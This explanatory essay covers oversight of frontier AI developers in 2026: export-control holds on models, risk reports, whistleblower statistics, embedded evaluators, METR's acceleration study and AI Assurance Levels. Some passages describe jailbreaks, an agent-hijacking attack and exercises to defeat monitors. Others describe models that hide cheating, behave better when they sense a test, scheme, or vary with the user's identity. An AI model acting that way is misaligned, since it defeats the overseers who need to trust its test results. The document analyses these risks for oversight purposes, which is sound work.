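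Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, a result in which it has an obvious interest. It names eight of these models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

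In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that officials had acted on their own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. As S&P Global (2026) reported, he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for such assessments. He also said other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require such a review. S&P Global's report of the hearing mentions no threshold that Fable had crossed.

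Ball doubted that the administration had the expertise to make such judgements. He wrote in June that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the spring crisis over Mythos. This seems to conflict with Kessler's testimony, though Ball was relaying reports, and the order may not have covered the whole period.

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because the model would have "Mythos-like" capability, according to an Axios report cited in Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also warned Altman not to proceed without approval from more agencies, according to The Decoder.

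OpenAI confirmed the limited release on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. The company was also thinking about its future dealings with the government. Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions.

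"Mythos-like" compares a model with a competitor's product. The term gives a rough idea of how capable a model must be to worry officials, but it does not specify which safeguards would satisfy them. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 did not reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own framework. The government evidently wanted something more, and Ball argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what it was.

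Others share this criticism. In *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, Gold (2026) found confusion among AI companies about which agency was in charge, because the White House made the request to OpenAI while Commerce issued the order to Anthropic. She quotes Brad Carson, who runs a political group that supports AI safety rules, calling the approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

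There are grounds to doubt that the directive was lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, yet restricted all foreign nationals. It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model on its servers and reads the reply. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive on this point. Anthropic nevertheless complied within hours, so even a penalty of doubtful legality can be a powerful incentive.

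Most of these critics accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic says it should have that power, provided that officials follow a transparent process set out in law. Ball considers the security concerns serious. Officials also had some excuse for lacking a standard in June, because the deadline for their framework was still weeks away.

Ball overstated his case when he predicted that the government would refuse every general release until it had some kind of safety standard. The government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable four days later. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Developers now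 knew that approval was possible, but they still had no published list of the requirements for it.

The pressure changed Anthropic's behaviour. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scale scores how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

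It is less clear whether the new classifier made anyone safer. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It fixed a real weakness if the government is right, but if Anthropic is right that the jailbreak revealed nothing dangerous, customers get more refusals for very little benefit. The draft scale might have helped settle the question, but nobody had agreed on one in June.

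The main lesson for other developers was to stay on good terms with officials. Anthropic had tested its safeguards with the government beforehand and still had to withdraw its models, so a rival could not safely assume that careful preparation would protect it. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. Knowing this gives a developer good reason to hand over a model early, but much less guidance on how secure the model has to be.

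The White House said in early August that it had completed the framework on time, but it would not disclose its contents. Fortune (2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details, and The Next Web reported that both the tests and the threshold for coverage were classified. The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

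If a standard is secret, judges, insurers, investors and customers can't use it to reward or punish a developer, which leaves the government to apply nearly all the pressure. Companies that know the standard can still try to follow it. Secrecy also has some advantages. A developer can't easily train a model to pass a test it has never seen, and a published list of dangerous cyber capabilities might help attackers.

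In December 2026, developers were still promising to write some of their own standards. On 3 December, administration officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

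## How outsiders find out what a developer does

In the formula for the expected penalty, *d* is the chance that a regulator sees a breach. It depends on how information leaves the company, whether through its own publications, outside assessors or employees. Brundage considers the first two routes "inherently imperfect", so he also wants protection for whistleblowers.

### What developers publish

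A developer can publish test results, descriptions of its safeguards and its own estimates of risk. Outsiders can check some of this easily. If a developer reports a model's score on a public safety benchmark, anyone with access to the model can run the same questions. Claims about how a developer trains its models, or what its staff do with them before release, are much harder to check, so readers mostly have to trust the developer.

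Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had missed, and revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks.

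Readers have good reason to believe an admission like this, because it embarrasses the company. But a developer can disclose only the problems it knows about. Before Anthropic noticed the gap, it could have honestly told the public that it knew of no such problem.

A developer may also know more than it is willing to publish. When Anthropic explained why its Mythos Preview model was so much more capable than earlier ones, it said that its researchers had made the relevant advances without significant help from AI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that its evidence came from interviews with the people involved. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail than it published.

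METR later read the August Risk Report alongside a private version and other unpublished data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's progress was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers could not have discovered this from the 186 public pages alone.

### What employees report, and what their silence is worth

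Employees can report things that a company would not publish, such as a skipped test or a false statement to a regulator. A specific report gives officials something to investigate. The absence of reports is harder to interpret, but a simple calculation can be used to roughly estimate how much legal protection changes its meaning.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 developers are flagrantly breaking a standard. If the law protects whistleblowers well, employees at 16 of those 20 report the breach. Employees at four of the 80 compliant developers also mistakenly report a breach. That leaves 80 developers with no report, of which four are breaking the standard. An outsider who hears nothing about a particular developer can therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it is breaking the standard from 20% to 5%.

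If protection is weak, employees may report only two of the 20 breaches, and employees at only one compliant developer may make a mistaken report. Of the 97 developers with no reports, 18 are breaking the standard. That is about 19%, compared with 20% of all developers, so the outsider learns almost nothing from the absence of a report.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result:

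chance of a breach given silence = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here *p* is the chance of a breach before the outsider considers the silence, *r* is the chance that somebody reports a real breach, and *f* is the chance of a mistaken report when there is no breach. Brundage also raises the possibility of paying whistleblowers a bounty, which he says has worked in finance. The last row of the table assumes that a bounty brings out more real breaches and also many more mistaken reports. All the numbers are invented.

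| Protection | *r* | *f* | Chance of a breach if nobody reports one | Chance of a breach if somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 19% | 67% |
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.05 | 5% | 80% |
| Strong, with a bounty | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3% | 53% |

On these assumptions, the bounty makes a lack of reports slightly more reassuring but each report less reliable, so an agency would need more staff to investigate reports. A bounty paid only for confirmed breaches would probably attract fewer mistaken reports.

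The calculation applies only to breaches that employees recognise. Nobody at Anthropic could have reported the gap in its classifiers before somebody noticed it. The public can also infer less from silence if whistleblowers report to a government agency in confidence, as some American proposals envisage, because the agency would hear about complaints that the public would not.

### Why a test of the finished model is not enough

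External assessment can uncover problems that neither the company nor its employees know about. In the simplest kind, an assessor uses the product much as a customer would and looks for failures. In 2025 the US government's CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software for its user. It had early access and later attacked the released version.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's agent, which it first thought were useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in.

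Tests like this show how a finished product behaves under the conditions the tester tries, but they miss dangers that arise earlier. A developer's own staff can use a new model before the public does, sometimes with access to valuable code and computing power, so a test just before release may come too late. METR argued in January 2025 that pre-release testing is an inadequate framework for managing risk because models can be dangerous before public deployment. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did so during an internal cybersecurity exercise.

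Testing a finished model also shows little about how it came to behave as it does. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful results. If the reward system doesn't detect cheating, it can end up rewarding it, and if it punishes only the cheating it detects, it can teach the model to hide it. A model that learned to be honest may therefore give the same answers in a final test as one that learned to conceal its dishonesty. An assessor who can see the training records and versions of the model saved during training has a much better chance of telling them apart.

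Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. A good result is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have done badly. If a dangerous model can tell it is being tested and behaves well until the test ends, it also passes, and the assessor learns very little. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that such a model could appear benign during evaluation and act differently once deployed.

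Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed this awareness 1–2% of the time, and some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning showed it 20.6% of the time. Because these are different kinds of model, the figures do not establish a steady trend. More tellingly, models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. An ordinary test would therefore have made at least those models look safer than they were.

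Apollo Research wants outsiders to have deeper access to models, including their internal workings, and to assess training runs. It concedes that developers know far more about their own runs than an outsider could learn. But it argues that finding out whether a model is scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, takes skills that a company does not need to build a product. If such assessments became routine, one outside group could develop those skills and use them at several companies. The group could read the secret material and publish only its conclusion.

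Apollo would benefit from this arrangement, since it does this kind of work. Developers also have reason to worry about leaks. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An assessor with a developer's training records would be a much more attractive target.

### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

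On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress. The first step of his plan was to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

The companies and the assessors then had to agree on terms. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR responded on 14 October by proposing private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

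Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. For the same reason, even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

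METR is the only organisation in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. An evaluator in the middle tier receives less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may dispute in public. An evaluator in the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

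Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. Banks must accept the examiners a regulator sends, but Anthropic chose METR itself and can presumably withdraw the invitation.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's agreement is the most fully documented. Apollo will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's control, whether demanding tests bring out this behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's terms at Anthropic.

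| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
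| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | OpenAI approves employees in advance, and Apollo must involve it before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information, defined in advance | OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
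| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may publicly dispute redactions | Apollo publishes two reports and may explain how redactions affect them |

Apollo's terms also restrict how it can use what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it can verify it independently or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms at length in his newsletter, thezvi.

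The other three assessors at OpenAI have different tasks. METR, which had proposed a much broader survey, will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings.

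Critics objected that this was far less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the original promise "an awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly abandoning it.

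OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. It also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

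The critics are right about the promise. An employee can normally talk to colleagues without an approved list, and the absence of an industry standard does not explain why OpenAI offered less than Anthropic had a month earlier. But the narrow scopes have a practical advantage. Apollo has four specific claims to test, so readers will see whether it addressed them. An assessor with broad access and no set questions could spend months inside a company and report little.

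A more serious weakness, as thezvi points out, is that none of the first four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Brundage's third lever is supposed to establish this. Transluce may come closer in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to examine how test results affect decisions to release a model. At Anthropic, METR can already publish its views on the company's practices. Access, scope and duration affect how much confidence an assessment deserves, and the AI Assurance Levels proposed in 2026 grade audits by these features.

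### When evidence has to work alone

Developers sometimes act on a finding without the threat of a penalty. OpenAI says its work with CAISI led to real security improvements, and it had an obvious commercial reason to fix ChatGPT Agent, since customers would not want an assistant that strangers could hijack.

Outsiders have also tested companies' internal monitoring. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October it reported a three-week exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI then agreed in principle to a broader test, though the two sides still had to settle its scope. A company that relies on AI agents wants to know if its monitoring fails, so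 its interests and the public's largely coincide.

Companies have less reason to cooperate when the results might help a competitor. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several companies, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capability or safety. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledges in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently at any time and that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. METR stood by its conclusions and called the pilot an excellent step forward, but it wanted clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and the public.

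This restraint probably made it easier to recruit the companies, but it also weakens the market incentives in Brundage's scheme. If the assessor avoids showing which developers are safer, insurers can't charge those developers less and business customers can't identify them as the safer suppliers.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

Slowing down would cost a developer far more than fixing a software flaw. On 5 November 2026 METR published evidence about the speed of progress at Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for a slowdown two months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

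Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, records of improvements in training methods, staff surveys and internal documents about autonomous research. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report extensively, Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

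The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the growth of that score before and after October 2025:

acceleration = yearly growth since October 2025 ÷ yearly growth before October 2025

The result was a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. METR also judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because METR also doubts how well the index captures the progress that matters.

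The unreleased models made a considerable difference. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer models that the public had not seen. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. An outsider who looked only at released models could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump and not a lasting change in pace.

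METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI, but was very uncertain about this. Staff mainly used the models as assistants, and METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

In informal Slack polls, employees put the productivity gain from the newest internal model much higher, at about 12 times. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

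METR's estimate could be too high. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later increase. The estimate could also prove too low as AI takes over more research tasks. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

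Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers what kind of access it had and whether a conclusion depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

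His second reason has some merit, since a guide to faster AI research could increase the danger that METR was measuring. But the same details could show whether METR's explanation of the acceleration is correct. McCandlish said that the study was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme, under which Anthropic can remove only predefined categories of information. The heavy redactions therefore do not show how that programme will work.

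Even in redacted form, the report told informed people something new. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi.

The finding may trigger the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. But Anthropic applies the policy itself. McCandlish promised that the company would publish an analysis in the coming weeks of its speed and where it stood against the policy.

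Even if Anthropic agreed with Cotra, its policy would not necessarily require it to stop, because it no longer promises to pause in a close race. Outside pressure might not help either, because Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that month, and investors could easily take a doubling in research speed as good news.

Before responding, a government would need the evidence that Anthropic removed. The quarterly reports that ARI proposes might supply some of it. In the meantime, thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to obtain the full report.

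## How audits test a developer against a standard

Auditors systematically compare a developer with a standard, as Ajeya Cotra did informally when she compared METR's findings about Anthropic's speed with the threshold in the company's own policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) says an auditor should verify the developer's claims, such as how much computing power it used, and also evaluate its systems and practices against a standard. The evaluation is needed because a developer can truthfully describe an inadequate practice.

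To evaluate a practice, an auditor needs criteria that exist before the audit starts. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, gives the example of an accounting firm that compares a company's financial statement with a recognised accounting standard. Without such a standard, the firm could report only whether the accounts looked reasonable to its staff. If another firm disagreed, nobody could show that either was wrong.

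Frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of auditing criteria, according to Brundage and colleagues. They want auditors to draw on the law, industry practice and the developer's own safety policies. Existing laws mostly require a developer to have a policy but specify little about what it must contain, so an auditor often has to judge the developer against its own promises.

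This gives developers a reason to make few promises and word them vaguely. There are also few criteria of any kind for some harms. Brundage and colleagues found that the California and New York laws do not cover problems such as emotional dependence on chatbots, and that company policies and the EU's code cover them only partially.

### One audit from claim to conclusion

Under a hypothetical developer's framework, if a model solves more than 20% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, the developer may release it only with classifiers that block at least 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer tests a new model, reports a score of 12%, and concludes that the classifier rule does not apply. These numbers are invented.

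The auditor first repeats the developer's test on the same version of the model and also gets 12%, so the claim is true. The auditor then gives the model better tools and several attempts at each task, as a determined attacker would, and the score rises to 31%. At that score, the rule about classifiers applies. The auditor sends the classifiers 1,000 harmful requests and they block 970, or 97%. The developer therefore falls short of its own standard, even though it reported its test honestly.

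The developer might object that its framework didn't specify how hard a tester had to try. If that is true, the two sides can again offer only opinions, because 12% and 31% are both correct results of different tests. A usable criterion therefore has to include the method of testing as well as the pass mark.

The auditor also has to state how certain the finding is. If the classifiers blocked 99% of such requests, they would let through about 10 in 1,000, and the chance of letting through 30 or more would be less than one in a million. If the auditor had sent only 100 requests and three had got through, the evidence would be much weaker, since classifiers that met the standard would let through three or more about 8% of the time. Both calculations apply only to requests like the ones the auditor tried, and real attackers look for the kinds that classifiers miss.

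Brundage and colleagues would let the developer correct factual errors in the draft report and record its objections. They also suggest that auditors register their questions, measures and pass marks in advance, so that nobody can change the pass marks after seeing the results. The final report would give the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

The level of assurance accounts for doubts that the statistics leave out, such as whether the model on sale differs from the one the auditor tested, or whether the developer has a more dangerous model that it never mentioned.

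### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) from one to four, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What the audit can find | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to elicit; practice that differs from the paperwork; deliberate concealment |
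| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | A partial view of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; safety cases and records of decisions; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | A full view of every model; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
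| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could also conclude that the developer followed its own release procedure, and would check that the tested model is the one customers use.

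The levels are partly meant to prevent abstraction errors, the paper's term for treating a correct finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. A developer may protect its public product very well but store its model weights carelessly. An accurate report can also become misleading if the developer changes a filter or gives the model a new tool the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when any of them changes.

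They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which could be, for example, those that in the past year have produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

The reasoning rests on a trade-off between cost and confidence. The newest systems are the least understood, so mistakes about them are likely to matter most. AAL-1 is also achievable now, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

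AAL-1 sets a low bar for checking whether a developer follows its standard. The auditor accepts most of the developer's statements without verifying them and learns about its procedures only as they apply to one system. The paper acknowledges that some other professions would not call this an audit. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor relies mainly on direct evidence.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. The main obstacle is that an auditor can't easily show that nothing is missing. One partial remedy is compute accounting, in which the auditor compares the work a developer's chips have done with the training runs and other uses in its records. If the records account for only 90% of the work, the other 10% could include a large hidden training run. But compute accounting is hard to do well, and it would not catch an employee who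 carries model weights out on a USB stick.

They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They model AAL-4 on the verification of arms control treaties and think it might one day be needed to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. Even the work of METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic falls short of AAL-3, since they can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models.

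The levels are new and largely untested. Brundage and colleagues call them preliminary sketches. They derived the levels from reasoning and from other industries, not from comparing AI audits that found more with those that found less.

### What internal audit adds

A developer can also have its own employees check whether its controls work. Schuett argues that frontier developers need an internal audit function, a team that examines how well the company manages risk and reports directly to the board. Under the Three Lines Model, a framework that most listed companies use, the teams that build products manage the risks. Specialists, such as security experts, support and challenge those teams, and internal auditors tell the board whether the arrangement is working.

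An internal auditor would give the board an independent account of how executives and committees decide that safeguards are sufficient. Schuett adds that the internal audit team could receive reports from whistleblowers. He also warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether its staff can recognise bad practices.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out what an internal audit team should examine. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because users discover new jailbreaks and developers change the model. Producing them also takes the scarcest expertise and is the most likely to delay a release. Findings about surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, last longer. Findings about governance, such as who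 can override a decision to delay a release, last longest and cost the least to produce.

How often a check is worth repeating depends on how quickly the thing it tests changes. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three would fall between annual audits. Findings about a model's refusals would therefore probably be out of date by the end of the year, though findings about the board's oversight could still be accurate.

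One proposal is that a company could employ its own head of audit and hire outside specialists for particular tasks. Employees could then handle the most sensitive information, and the outsiders would add some independence. The EU's code of practice already gives developers a reason to consider this. Signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company manages systemic risk adequately, but they can choose who that is.

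Internal audit mainly serves the board, which can correct a problem it knows about before an outsider arrives. Brundage and colleagues fairly object that internal audit alone cannot give the public credible assurance, because the auditors work for the company. Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run companies may be more likely to have good internal auditors in the first place, so we cannot tell from these studies how much an AI developer would gain.

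### When the standard is at fault

An audit can also show that a standard needs to change. If the developer in the example had met both of its numbers and criminals had still used its model to attack a hospital, the 99% requirement might be too low, or the hacking tasks might be the wrong ones. Other industries revise their standards in this way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that American regulators re-evaluate pesticides as the science changes, and that building codes are updated to reflect new knowledge about earthquakes and fires.

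Revision of this kind improves a standard only if the tests measure what they claim to measure. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that many of the harmlessness benchmarks Ren and colleagues examined in 2024 mostly reflected a model's general capability. A developer could meet a standard based on such a benchmark just by making its models more capable, which might also make them more dangerous.

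Even a test that measures the right quality may provide little evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, called the situation "a mess" and said the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to systems of several interacting agents.

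Models can also behave differently depending on who they think is asking. In August 2026 Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the identity of the user. Krywko reported in Scientific American (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that the models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user for an employee of an AI company, although the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

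Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behavior without the model detecting that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling ordinary use does not let anyone anticipate new problems. An auditor probably needs both records of real use, which reveal past failures, and tests, which can reveal some failures before they happen.

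Testing still has value despite these limits. Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on their tasks to pursue some very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. Stosz and Reuel both co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing*, so some people who want more audits are also frank about the limits of the tests auditors use.

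Even a valid test can become a box-ticking exercise. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people who have to meet a target tend to pursue the number and neglect its purpose. SecureBio evaluated the biological capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model in four business days, although OpenAI had agreed to five. That would satisfy a law requiring an outside evaluation before every release, but AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

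NPR reported that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. Readers can therefore take the shortfall into account, which they could not do if the legal record showed only that an evaluation had taken place. Short deadlines also seem common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

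Standards can also drift towards whatever is easiest to measure. Casper and colleagues give the example of social bias in language models. A developer can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hateful statements about a group, and count how often it still makes them. The same model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits, which is harder to detect and score. If each revision of a standard relies on data from the last round of tests, openly hateful statements will get more and more attention and the subtler bias very little.

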